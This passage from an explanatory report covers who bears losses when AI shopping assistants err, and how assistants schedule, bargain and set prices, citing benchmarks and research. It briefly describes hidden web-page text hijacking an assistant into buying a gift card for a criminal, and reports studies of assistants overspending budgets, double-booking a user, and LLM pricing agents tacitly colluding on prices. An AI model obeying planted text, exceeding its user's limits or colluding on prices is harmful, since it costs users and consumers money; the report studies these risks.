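But the directive excludes hotel rooms, catering, car rental and leisure services for a specific date or period. Britain has kept the same exception, which exists because these businesses set aside capacity that they may be unable to resell if the customer withdraws. Reservations are therefore harder to undo than most purchases, and Ana has to rely on the hotel's cancellation terms, its goodwill or the legal arguments above. A restaurant table is usually less of a problem because many restaurants allow free cancellation, but a prepaid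 dinner for a fixed evening also falls under the exception.

US law gives buyers no general right to withdraw from online purchases, but some rules help travellers. Since July 2024, California has required hotels and booking services to allow free cancellation for 24 hours after confirming a reservation, if the customer booked at least 72 hours before check-in. Where this rule applies, Ana could cancel even a "non-refundable" booking without proving that anyone made a mistake. She would have to learn of the booking within those 24 hours, so her assistant should report each booking immediately instead of waiting until it has planned the whole weekend.

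## Who pays for a purchase the user did not want

Even if Ana owes a seller money under contract law, she may be able to get it back from her bank, because separate rules govern payments. Suppose her statement shows a $300 charge that she didn't want. A thief may have broken into her assistant and bought a gift card. The assistant may have misread her and booked a non-refundable room for the wrong weekend. Or a fake hotel website may have deceived the assistant into paying for a room that doesn't exist. These are the likely results in the United States:

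| Cause of the $300 charge | Debit card | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| A thief used the assistant | Bank or seller loses most or all of it if Ana reports promptly | Bank or seller loses at least $250 |
| The assistant misread Ana | Ana loses $300 | Ana loses $300 |
| A fake hotel deceived the assistant | Uncertain, but the card network's dispute procedure may return the money | Ana can probably recover the money |

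The provider is missing from the table because payment law mainly divides losses among customers, banks and sellers. Ana would usually need a different kind of claim to make the provider pay.

### Debit cards in the United States

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, sets the rules for debit payments in Regulation E. Under the regulation's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it.

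The thief's gift card clearly qualifies. CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* give a very similar example, in which a fraudster hacks into a consumer's phone and uses its mobile wallet to pay by debit card. The bank must investigate promptly and may not require the customer to contact the seller first. Carelessness, such as writing a PIN on the card, does not increase what the customer owes.

What Ana loses depends on how quickly she reports the theft. According to eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, she owes at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning that someone has stolen her card or code. After that the limit is $500. If the thief made the $300 charge within those two days, she owes only $50 even if she reports late, but a charge on the third day could cost her all $300 if the bank shows that a prompt report would have prevented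 it. If a statement shows an unauthorised transfer and she doesn't report it within 60 days, her liability is unlimited for later transfers that a report would have stopped. Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, explains that if nobody has stolen a card or code, she owes nothing as long as she reports within the 60 days. It is unclear whether a stolen login for an assistant counts as a stolen code. This may not matter much, because the card networks usually promise zero liability for unauthorised debit payments, with some exclusions.

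The result is very different when the assistant misreads Ana. A transfer is not unauthorised if the consumer gave the card or code to the person who made it, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer use it. Under the CFPB's official commentary, the consumer is fully liable even if that person, such as a relative or co-worker, exceeds their authority. BankersOnline, an advice site for bank staff, discusses a customer's daughter who was allowed to use a debit card for her own legal expenses but also paid her boyfriend's bail with it. The site says the bank does not have to refund the bail payment.

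That rule is settled for human helpers, but we can only predict how a court would apply it to an AI assistant, because Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and an assistant is neither. A court could treat the assistant as Ana's tool, in which case she made the payment herself. Or it could treat the provider as the person to whom she gave her card, in which case the rule about relatives applies. Ana would have to pay under either interpretation, so that prediction is fairly safe.

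Regulation E also counts an "incorrect" transfer as an error, but Ana would probably struggle to get the charge corrected on that ground, because the hotel charged the price it had quoted and the mistake was in the booking. She can still protect herself against further mistakes by telling the bank that the assistant may no longer use her card. Telling only the provider might not be enough.

Some providers may have their own duties under Regulation E. According to the CFPB, a company that isn't a bank counts as a financial institution if it issues a means of access to an account and agrees to provide electronic transfers. Its example is a mobile wallet that makes debit payments from a customer's bank account. An assistant provider's payment wallet could qualify, depending on who issues the payment token. The provider would then have to investigate errors and refund unauthorised transfers,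 but a purchase made because the assistant misread the user's request would still not count as unauthorised.

### Credit cards and chargebacks

Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. The cardholder owes nothing when someone without authority orders online using only the card's details. But according to the CFPB, a cardholder who lets someone use the card is liable even if that person exceeds the permission they were given, just as with debit cards.

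Regulation Z is stricter in one respect, because it treats a charge as authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority under state law. In *DBI Architects v. American Express* (2004), both sides agreed that an employee who had used a company's card had neither actual nor implied authority. The appeals court held that the company had nevertheless created apparent authority by repeatedly paying the bills without objecting. A user who ignores several small mistakes by an assistant could face the same argument over a large one.

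Even an honest complaint may be hard to prove. A card issuer investigating a claim may compare the purchase with the customer's earlier ones and check where the goods went. If an assistant orders the wrong coat from Ana's usual shop and has it sent to her home, this evidence suggests that she ordered it herself. Conversely, the law firm Freshfields (2026) warns that an assistant's legitimate activity can match patterns that banks now treat as signs of fraud. It suggests that banks could also consider the user's original instruction and the assistant's digital identity.

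Credit cards offer better protection than debit cards when a seller or criminal deceives the assistant. Suppose hidden text on a web page makes Ana's assistant buy a $300 gift card for a criminal. Under Regulation Z's commentary, which covers credit cards, unauthorised use includes a transaction that a person "otherwise initiated" through fraud, even if that person never obtained the card. This seems to cover a hijacked assistant. Regulation E's commentary, which covers debit cards, refers only to a person who obtained the card or code through fraud or robbery, so a bank could argue that it doesn't apply because the criminal never had Ana's card. The difference is untested, but it is a reason to have an assistant pay by credit card rather than debit card.

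The fake hotel is a slightly different problem, because the payment went to the seller the assistant chose. Regulation Z lets a cardholder raise a valid complaint against the seller with the card issuer, for up to the amount still unpaid. The complaint would be valid if the room doesn't exist, but the cardholder must first try to resolve it with the seller. The purchase must also generally be over $50 and take place in the cardholder's home state or within 100 miles of their address. State law decides where an online purchase takes place.

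The card networks' procedure, the chargeback, is often simpler and also covers debit cards. The customer's bank reverses the payment and takes the money from the seller's bank, which normally recovers it from the seller. If the fake hotel has disappeared, the seller's bank bears the loss. When a thief has used a card online, the seller usually bears the loss. If the customer's bank authenticated the purchase through the networks' 3-D Secure system, that bank usually bears it instead.

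A chargeback for an undelivered or misdescribed purchase does not help a user whose assistant booked a real hotel for the wrong weekend. The card networks' zero-liability promise does not clearly help either, because it covers unauthorised payments. Mastercard acknowledges the problem in an article on shopping agents. It gives hypothetical examples of an agent ordering teal trousers, or ordering underwear because it followed the British meaning of "pants", and calls these "understandable mistakes". If a network refunded all such mistakes, it would have to charge the refunds to sellers who had delivered exactly what the assistant ordered, or find the money elsewhere.

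### How Europe links approval to a payment

According to the law firm Ashurst, a payment is authorised under the EU's current Payment Services Directive, PSD2, only if the payer consented to it. A bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss after losing a card, or all of it if they were grossly negligent. If Ana's assistant reads and enters the security codes that her bank sends her, the bank might accuse her of gross negligence for sharing them.

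European law also requires banks to check that the customer is the one paying. This check, called strong customer authentication, uses two independent factors, such as a phone and a face scan, from three categories: something the customer knows, something they have and something they are. For an online payment, the approval must also be linked to a specific amount and payee. If Ana approves $300 for one hotel, the assistant cannot use that approval to pay another hotel or to spend $320.

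This works well when Ana approves each purchase, but a standing instruction to book any suitable room under $300 doesn't specify the hotel or the exact price. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, argues that strong authentication becomes impossible when assistants pay without any contact with the customer. A fresh check for each payment is impossible in that case, but the rules have exceptions. Banks can exempt payments under €30, payments to sellers the customer has listed as trusted, and some low-risk payments of up to €500. A customer can also authenticate once and let a seller collect later payments, as with a streaming subscription. But the customer has already chosen that seller, whereas an assistant may find the hotel weeks after receiving the instruction.

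The newsletter Open Banker proposes that a single authentication could link an assistant to its user and cover its later payments. This would be convenient, but it would remove the protection of approving an amount and a payee. Pinsent Masons suggest keeping part of that protection by first establishing what the user originally authorised, such as a budget of £100, and then checking whether each payment stayed within those limits. If a payment did not, the company that deployed the assistant might have to take some responsibility.

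The test would work for limits that a bank can check. A payment of £120 from a £100 budget is outside the authorisation, so the bank could refuse or refund it. But a $300 room on the wrong weekend might meet every limit the bank can check. The payment would then be authorised even though the booking was wrong. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) describes this as an authorised agent producing an unauthorised outcome.

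European law has one refund right that doesn't depend on proving a payment was unauthorised. Customers can ask for their money back within eight weeks if a seller collects a payment whose exact amount they did not approve in advance, and the amount is higher than they could reasonably have expected. This could help Ana if a car rental company collected $900 when she expected about $300, but not if she was charged the price she expected for a room on a date she didn't want.

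The EU is replacing PSD2 with a new directive and a directly applicable Payment Services Regulation. Negotiators agreed on the reform in November 2025. A European Parliament committee approved the regulation by 50 votes to 2 (Agence Europe, *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026), and the Council adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). Parliament still had to vote. European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026) does not list the regulation among the highlights of the late-November session, so it was probably still not law in early December. The regulation will enter into force 20 days after publication and apply 21 months later, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. If the EU published it in January 2027, it would apply from about November 2028.

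The agreed reform would make banks refund customers deceived by a fraudster posing as their bank, but not by one posing as a hotel. Britain goes further for bank transfers. Since October 2024, banks there have had to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into sending one, up to £85,000. Freshfields suggests that regulators might use these rules as a model when an assistant exceeds a spending limit or processes a fraudulent payment. The rules fit the fake hotel much better than the spending limit, because an assistant can overspend without anyone committing fraud. According to the payment company GoCardless, the Mills Review, a British government-backed study of AI in finance, concluded that the payment rules are based on the assumption that a person approves each transaction.

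### What retailers and providers put in their terms

Retailers have started to address this question in their terms and conditions. Tech Newsday's *Target says customers are liable for purchases by its AI assistant* (2026) reports that the American retailer changed its terms to make customers responsible for purchases by its upcoming assistant, which runs on Google's Gemini. TechSpot describes the change similarly.

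The wording of Target's *Terms & Conditions* (2026), dated 22 March, suggests that Target meant outside assistants instead. The section applies to an assistant that the customer has authorised to use their Target account and that Target has also approved. It calls this a "third-party" agent, disclaims responsibility for the agent's conduct, and does not mention Gemini. Both accounts could be partly right if Google's assistant is one that Target approves, but the terms do not support the claim that Target was disclaiming the mistakes of an assistant it runs itself.

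Under these terms, purchases by an approved assistant are "considered transactions authorized by you". Another sentence covers only actions within the permissions the customer approved, so Ana could rely on it if she limited her assistant to $100 and it spent $300. Target also promises to consider the permissions in force, the evidence of authorisation and the applicable law when it evaluates a dispute. Customers must review what the assistant does and promptly report anything outside its permissions. ConductAtlas' *User Must Monitor Agent Activity* (2026), an entry in a database of company terms, found this duty still in place on 8 August.

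Target bans assistants it has not approved, and a separate clause makes customers responsible for all activity under their account. A customer who uses an unapproved assistant could therefore break the terms and still have to pay for what it buys. The effect on ordinary shopping may be mild, since a Target spokesperson told the press that normal returns would apply. Walmart warns that its own assistant, Sparky, may make errors or misunderstand customers, according to Tech Newsday. The warning gives customers a reason to check the assistant's work, but unlike Target's clause, it does not by itself make them responsible for every purchase.

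A retailer's terms also cannot remove the protections for debit payments. The CFPB points to a federal law that says no agreement between a consumer and "any other person" can waive them. Target's terms therefore cannot make a thief's purchase count as authorised. But Ana's acceptance of those terms may help to show that she gave her assistant authority, which is the main issue when it misunderstands her.

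Providers also limit their own liability. In 2025, OpenAI's US terms of use capped it at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous twelve months. A subscriber paying $20 a month could recover at most $240, less than the cost of Ana's room. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* notes that American courts might find disclaimers that put all responsibility on users unconscionable and refuse to enforce them. A cap like OpenAI's is easier to defend than a complete exclusion. European consumers have stronger protection because unfair standard terms do not bind them under EU law. A term may be unfair if it inappropriately limits a consumer's rights when a company performs badly.

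### Claims against the provider

Product liability seems a natural way to recover the loss. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the producer was careless. The producer cannot exclude this liability in its terms.

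However, the directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that the person doesn't use for work, but not purely financial loss. If Ana's assistant ordered a meal containing gluten despite her instructions and she became ill, she might have a claim. If it deleted her family photographs while tidying her files, she could claim the cost of recovering them. She would get nothing under the directive for the $300 room. American courts generally reach the same result through the economic loss rule, which leaves purely financial losses from a defective product to contract law.

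Ana's better claim is therefore usually for breach of her contract with the provider. EU law requires digital services to match their description and to work as consumers can reasonably expect. It provides remedies such as a price reduction, but leaves compensation for other losses to national law. In Britain, a service provider must use reasonable care and skill. A wrong booking doesn't prove carelessness, since careful human assistants also make mistakes. But a provider would have a weak defence if it advertised that its assistant could book hotels and never tested whether it got the dates right. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

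### Should the provider bear the loss?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should often place a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. When an assistant misreads an instruction, that is probably the provider, because the hotel can't see what Ana asked for and the bank sees little more than a name and an amount.

Suppose an assistant makes a $300 mistake in one of every 500 bookings, an average loss of 60 cents per booking. The provider could add an automatic check that costs 5 cents per booking and catches 80% of the mistakes, saving 48 cents. The user could check every booking instead, but if their time is worth $2 per check, this would cost more than the mistakes do. Yet if the user bears the losses, the provider saves 5 cents per booking by leaving out the automatic check. Competition might not correct this, because someone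 who books once a month would encounter such a mistake about once in 42 years, too rarely to compare assistants well from experience.

The history of cash machines supports the argument. The computer scientists Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore reported in 2006 that American banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could prove that the customer was cheating, while British banks could usually blame the customer. British banks spent more on security but still suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore attributed this to carelessness among bank staff who knew they could dismiss complaints.

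One objection to always making the provider pay is that users would become careless too. Ana would have less reason to describe what she wanted or read a confirmation. She could also change her mind about the trip and blame the assistant. A bank can often show that a thief was in another city, but only Ana knows whether she wanted the old town or the station. Careful users would pay for these claims through higher prices.

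Providers might also respond by asking users to approve everything, which would protect the providers legally even if users stopped reading the requests. Some people run open-source assistants on their own computers, so there may be no provider with money to pay.

These objections apply much less if the provider pays only for overreach that can be proved from a record. If Ana wrote "12 June" and the assistant booked 19 June, comparing her instruction with the booking would settle the claim. If she wrote "somewhere nice" and disliked the hotel, she would bear the loss. She could also pay the first $50 of a proven loss, the same amount that American law leaves with a cardholder after a theft. That would give her a reason to read the confirmation, and the provider would still have a reason to get the date right because it would owe the other $250.

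## When assistants deal with other assistants

Ana's assistant has so far dealt with websites and people, but it may also have to deal with other assistants. How they interact depends on what their users want. If Ana's friends each use an assistant, the assistants mostly cooperate, because everyone wants to find an evening together. If a hotel lets an AI model quote its prices, Ana's assistant bargains with it, because Ana and the hotel both want a deal but disagree about the price. If another diner's assistant is trying to book the last table on the same night, the two assistants compete, because only one diner can have it.

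### Finding an evening for four friends

To arrange a dinner, Ana's assistant proposes a range of dates to her three friends' assistants. Those assistants check their users' calendars and reply with the evenings that work, ideally without explaining why the other evenings don't. Ana's assistant finds the evenings that appear on every list, picks the one the group likes best and asks everyone to confirm. One assistant then reserves the table.

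This can fail even though the friends want the same thing. Suppose all four are free on the same four evenings, and each mildly dislikes a different one. If every assistant reports its user's disliked evening as unavailable, no evening is left. Assistants should therefore make clear whether their user cannot make an evening or would just prefer another.

They also need to bring out facts that only one side knows, such as that Marta has to leave early. *HICO-Bench*, a test described in *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026), checks whether a joint plan fits both people's private conditions and whether the conversation supports that plan. It gives no separate credit for asking questions, because the other side may volunteer the decisive fact.

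Scheduling becomes harder when people want different times. Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026) tests an extreme case, in which another person's assistant requests a meeting and that person's preferences are the exact reverse of the user's. Both people are free at the same time in at least three slots, but the other assistant's first request always clashes with the user's calendar. The four models tested nearly always booked a meeting, but on average they accepted times closer to what the other person wanted. In one case, GPT-4.1 accepted the first proposal without checking the calendar and double-booked its user.

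### Bargaining over a price

When two assistants bargain, each side has a limit that it tries to keep secret. Suppose Ana would pay up to $300 for a room and the hotel would accept $220. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal, and the assistants exchange offers until one accepts or walks away. Microsoft Research measures how well the buyer did by its share of the gap:

share = (buyer's limit − price) / (buyer's limit − seller's limit)

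At $289, Ana would get 11/80 of the gap, or about 14%. At $240 she would get 75%.

In the benchmark's bargaining task, all four models closed nearly every deal but captured almost none of the gap for the buyer. In 95% of tasks, GPT-4.1 neither gathered information nor pushed back. The other three negotiated diligently in roughly 90% of tasks but still got poor results. Telling GPT-5.4 to work hard for its user raised its average share of the gap by only 12 percentage points. The seller always opened with a price above the buyer's limit, which may have influenced the later offers.

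How an assistant bargains also depends on its model. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models negotiate over 50 real products from electronics, vehicles and property. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including a copy of itself, and each negotiation lasted up to 30 rounds. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price.

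To measure what a weak model costs its user, the researchers compared 39 cases in which every pairing they examined had reached a deal. When DeepSeek-R1, a strong negotiator, represented both sides, the buyer got an average discount of 6%. Buyers with one of three weaker models paid 1.1% to 2.1% more than this baseline, and sellers with those models received 7% to 14% less. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so expensive property strongly affects these figures. On Ana's $289 room, a 2% difference would be about $6.

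Some buyers' assistants also overspent. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, accepted a price above its budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, while the other models did so in less than 5%. This happened only when the budget was below the retail price. When the budget was generous, some models revealed it when the seller asked, and then paid more than the listed price. Buyers also bargained less as their budgets rose, and the average discount shrank by almost nine percentage points.

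A cap enforced by the payment system would have stopped the purchases above budget, but not the overpayment below it. Ana could give her assistant a target of, say, $240 and set the $300 cap only in the payment system, so that the assistant doesn't know the cap and can't reveal it.

An assistant that bargains badly can still get a good price by comparing sellers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which assistants for up to 100 customers dealt with assistants for 300 businesses. In the restaurant version, each customer wanted one to three dishes and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. The customer's assistant searched for restaurants, asked them questions and paid for one of the orders they proposed. When the search returned the three best matches, assistants running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came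 close to the best possible result for customers.

With an ordinary search, increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 using minimal reasoning, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they found. They also favoured the first proposal to arrive, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. A hotel dealing with such assistants would gain more from replying a second sooner than from lowering its price. An assistant could avoid this bias by waiting until a set time to compare offers, or the platform could deliver all the offers at once.

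### Anthropic's market among its staff

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how assistants bargain over real people's belongings. In December 2025 the company's model, Claude, interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy. An assistant with a $100 budget then posted offers and haggled for each employee on the company's messaging system, without asking the employee to approve anything. The assistants made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for a snowboard identical to one the buyer already owned, and the employees exchanged the goods.

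Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel but carried out the deals from only one run. In that run and one other, every assistant used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced model at the time. In the other two runs, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead.

In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Across all four runs, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying it. The median price was $12, so these differences are substantial. A broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and for $38 when Haiku did. Telling an assistant to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference.

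The participants did not seem to notice which model they had. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. However, of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus run higher and 11 their Haiku run. That split could be due to chance, but a sample this small could also miss a real preference. Ana would be even less likely to notice, because she would normally see the result of only one run, while the participants could compare all four.

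### Has a user with a weaker assistant been wronged?

A worse price does not by itself mean that somebody has wronged Ana. She knows the hotel wants to charge more, and she can walk away. Few people would say a seller wrongs a buyer by hiring a good negotiator. If she knowingly chose a cheaper assistant that bargains less well, she may save more on the subscription than she loses on hotels.

A user has a stronger complaint if she could not have known how well her assistant would bargain. A provider misleads her if it advertises an assistant that "gets the best deal" without testing it, or moves her to a smaller model at busy times without telling her. A hotel wrongs her if it exploits a defect it knows her assistant has, for example by asking for her budget because it expects the assistant to reveal it, and then raising the price to match. This is more like taking advantage of a confused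 customer than bargaining hard.

Deals between assistants can be unfair as a whole even if no single deal wrongs anybody. Zhu and colleagues describe consumers with small models on their own devices negotiating against large merchants with powerful ones. If this added 2% to the price of every purchase, the cost would fall mostly on people who cannot afford a better assistant. Posted prices protect these consumers by removing the negotiation. Providers could also publish their assistants' scores on standard bargaining tests. Better training may narrow the gap too, and *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trains small models for this purpose on tasks that include haggling over prices and scheduling meetings.

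When both sides have better assistants, the gains may largely cancel out. If Ana pays $5 more per trip for an assistant that saves her $6, the hotel has a reason to upgrade too. Once it does, the room may go back to its old price, while both pay more for software.

### One hundred diners and sixty tables

When people compete for something scarce, their assistants can serve each of them well and still leave them worse off as a group. Suppose 100 diners each want a table on Saturday, and the town's restaurants have 60. Cancelling is free, so each assistant tries to hold three tables so its user can choose later. The 20 fastest assistants take all 60 tables, and the other 80 diners find nothing. An hour before dinner, the 20 diners each keep one table and release two, so 40 tables become available when most people have made other plans.

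If new diners take half of those tables, 40 people eat out and 20 tables stay empty. If each assistant had held only one table, 60 people would have eaten out.

The 20 diners with the fastest assistants are better off that evening. But suppose each diner is equally likely to be among the 20, a dinner is worth $30 to each of them, and a choice of three tables adds $6. If each assistant can book only one table, a diner has a 60% chance of a $30 dinner, worth $18 on average. With triple booking, a diner has a 20% chance of a $36 dinner and a 20% chance of a $30 dinner at a released table, worth $13.20 on average. Triple booking benefits the diners as a group only if more than 90% of the released tables are filled.

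Ana can't solve this by having her assistant reserve only one table. If the other assistants still reserve three each, she gives up her choice and hardly changes the result for anyone else. The laws on reselling reservations don't cover this, so the restaurants or the booking platform would have to change the rules.

**Deposits** make it costly to hold tables. The two extra tables are worth $6 to a diner, so a charge of just over $3 for each cancelled table would discourage triple booking. A deposit refundable until the day before would not prevent it, but would free the 40 tables a day earlier, when they are easier to fill. Any deposit is harder on people with little money, and a cancellation charge also penalises someone whose child falls ill.

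**Limits on holds** address the problem more directly, but a restaurant sees only its own reservations. If an assistant holds tables at three restaurants, only a shared platform or the assistant's provider can detect this. A provider could limit its assistants to one table per user, but those users would then lose tables to people using a competitor's assistant.

Queues usually reward speed, which gives people an even stronger reason to use software. A platform could instead collect requests until noon, put the diners in random order and give each in turn the table they ranked highest among those still free. An assistant would then gain nothing by acting quickly or misreporting its user's preferences. The platform would need to verify that each person entered only once. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to make more market designs feasible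 by making it easier to find out what people want and verify who they are.

### How software can raise prices without an agreement

Sellers' software can also affect Ana before any bargaining begins, by raising all the hotels' prices. Suppose several hotels charge a high price and each can see what the others charge. A hotel that cuts its price will win guests at first, but if the others cut theirs in response, they will all earn less. A program that accounts for this may keep its price high. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers avoid competing without agreeing to do so.

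It works only if sellers care enough about future profits. Let H be a seller's profit per round at the high price, D its profit in a round when it undercuts the others, and C its profit per round after they respond by competing. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the value it places on a dollar in the next round compared with a dollar now. Keeping the price high is at least as profitable as undercutting when

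H/(1 − d) ≥ D + dC/(1 − d), which simplifies to d ≥ (D − H)/(D − C)

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) describes a simulated market with four sellers in which H is 0.20, C is 0.08 and one possible price cut gives a D of 0.34. The threshold for that cut is 0.14/0.26, or about 0.54, so a seller that values the next round's profit at more than 54% of the current round's would do better not to make it.

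*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether language models behave like this. Two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each could see past prices but could not communicate with the other, and each was told to maximise long-run profit, with no suggestion that it should cooperate. The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts, and both led to prices above the competitive level. When the prompt repeated the importance of profit, the firms earned almost as much as a monopolist would. Prices were lower when the prompt pointed out that lower prices usually sell more.

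The models' written plans sometimes mentioned avoiding a price war. To test whether this affected prices, the researchers rewound the simulation and replaced a model's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The model then set substantially higher prices. An August 2026 update to the paper reports that the main results also hold with GPT-5.2.

Later studies examined markets in which the sellers differ. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used versions of the open model DeepSeek-R1 and varied the sellers' number, patience and access to data:

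| Sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient model and one focused on immediate profit | 10% |
| One model with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

These results suggest that having more sellers, or more varied ones, often protects consumers, but Lee's results are less reassuring. Lee tested inexpensive models from four companies, with four sellers in every market. When all four sellers used Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopolist could gain over normal competition. The figure was 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. Sellers using GPT captured none, but only because their prices drifted so high that they lost customers. Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion.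 The model that pushed prices up tended to earn less than the others, which undercut it slightly, so an authority that looked for the most profitable seller could miss the one leading the increase.

How a company sets up pricing software also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that models kept prices high when they set a new price every round and saw the full history of their rivals' prices. When models received summaries and updated their pricing only every 25 or 50 rounds, copies of the same model competing with each other moved towards competitive prices. A regulator therefore can't judge pricing software from its model and prompt alone.

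Forbidding collusion in the prompt may not work either. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested pairs of competing firms run by language models. Lee reports that a written prohibition did not reduce collusion in that experiment, but outside enforcement did.

There is also some evidence from real markets, which are more complicated than these simulations. A 2024 study of German petrol stations, cited by Lee, found that in local markets with only two stations, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. Buyers' assistants could push prices up or down. If they compare every hotel, a price cut wins more guests, so hotels have more reason to undercut each other. But the clear, machine-readable prices that help assistants compare hotels also help rival hotels notice a cut and respond quickly.

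### Competition law and shared software

Competition law generally prohibits agreements to raise prices, but not high prices themselves. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only contracts, combinations and conspiracies. EU law also covers "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly coordinate without a formal agreement. If each hotel's software learns independently to keep prices high, neither rule clearly applies.

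Companies still can't excuse themselves by blaming the software. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines treat a pricing algorithm as under the company's control, much as an employee is. Daniel Glad, a senior official at the US Justice Department, said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance" (quoted by Fish and colleagues).

The legal risk is greater when rivals use the same company's software, because it can pass information between them. In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommended rents to competing landlords using their non-public data. In a settlement announced in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' current non-public data to recommend rents. Keppo and colleagues think their result on unequal data supports the theory behind the case, because a seller that knows less about its rivals finds it harder to coordinate with them.

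Using the same software is not illegal in itself. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim by guests of Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing program. On appeal, the guests no longer argued that the hotels had agreed with each other. The court held that the separate licences did not restrain competition between the hotels, which remained free to ignore the program's recommendations.

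In Europe, companies can be presumed to have colluded if they knew about a common rule and did not object. In *Eturas* (2016), the administrator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system had messaged travel agencies to announce a 3% cap on online discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting or reporting it. By analogy, a hotel that learned that its software provider was limiting discounts at every competing hotel could face the same presumption if it said nothing.

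Some harm would fall outside even this broader European rule. *Institutional AI* cites research on platforms and sellers that separately learn complementary ways to exploit shopping assistants' biases. For example, a platform could decide which offers arrive first while sellers learn to reply quickly, and they would together exploit the assistants' habit of accepting the first proposal without needing any agreement between them.

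### Could buyers' assistants form a cartel?

If one provider's assistants represented half of the guests in Ana's town and all refused to pay more than $200 a night, hotels might have to give in, as they would to a cartel of buyers. Competition law applies to cartels of buyers as well as sellers. In *Mandeville Island Farms v. American Crystal Sugar* (1948), the US Supreme Court held that sugar refiners could not lawfully agree on the price they paid farmers for sugar beet. In 2020 the European Commission fined three companies a total of €260 million for coordinating to push down the price they paid for ethylene, a raw material for plastics.

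Unlike those buyers, which were businesses that had agreed with their competitors, Ana has made no agreement with other guests and probably doesn't know who they are. EU competition law also applies only to "undertakings", meaning those engaged in economic activity, and a person booking a holiday is not one. If each assistant simply bargains hard for its own user, the result is ordinary competition, even if the assistants run on the same model and often settle on similar prices.

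The provider's position differs because it is an undertaking and controls all the assistants. If it set a common maximum price, it would resemble a purchasing group. Such groups are often lawful and can benefit consumers, especially when they buy only a small share of what is sold. A provider with half the market would face much closer scrutiny, including under the rules against abuse of dominance. Low prices might please its users at first, but hotels could respond by cutting quality or closing. The provider could also keep part of the saving as commission.

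Another problem would arise if the same provider ran both Ana's assistant and the hotel's pricing software. The provider would know that Ana would pay $300 and that the hotel would accept $220. It could use this information to find a fair price quickly, or to favour whichever side paid it more. Keeping the two systems and their data separate would be the minimum safeguard.

### What consumers could gain

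Assistants that deal with each other could also save people a lot of time and money. Shahidi and colleagues expect them to lower the cost of searching, communicating and making contracts. Presenting the same work, Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) argue that many of the costs of using a market are labour costs, which AI could reduce sharply. MIT IDE's *How AI agents for commerce could shape future markets* gives the examples of switching mobile phone companies, negotiating a discount on internet service and checking whether one has enough insurance.

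Suppose Ana could save $60 a year on her internet bill by spending three hours comparing offers and talking to the company. If she values her time at $25 an hour, those three hours are worth $75 to her, more than she would save. The saving becomes worthwhile if an assistant does the work and needs only five minutes of her attention. People who dislike haggling, or are bad at it, may benefit most.

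The total gain would be smaller than this example suggests, because the higher prices paid by customers who don't complain help fund the discounts for those who do. If every customer's assistant asked for the discount, the company might end it and charge everyone a price in between. Customers who had never negotiated would still pay less, but those who always had might pay more.

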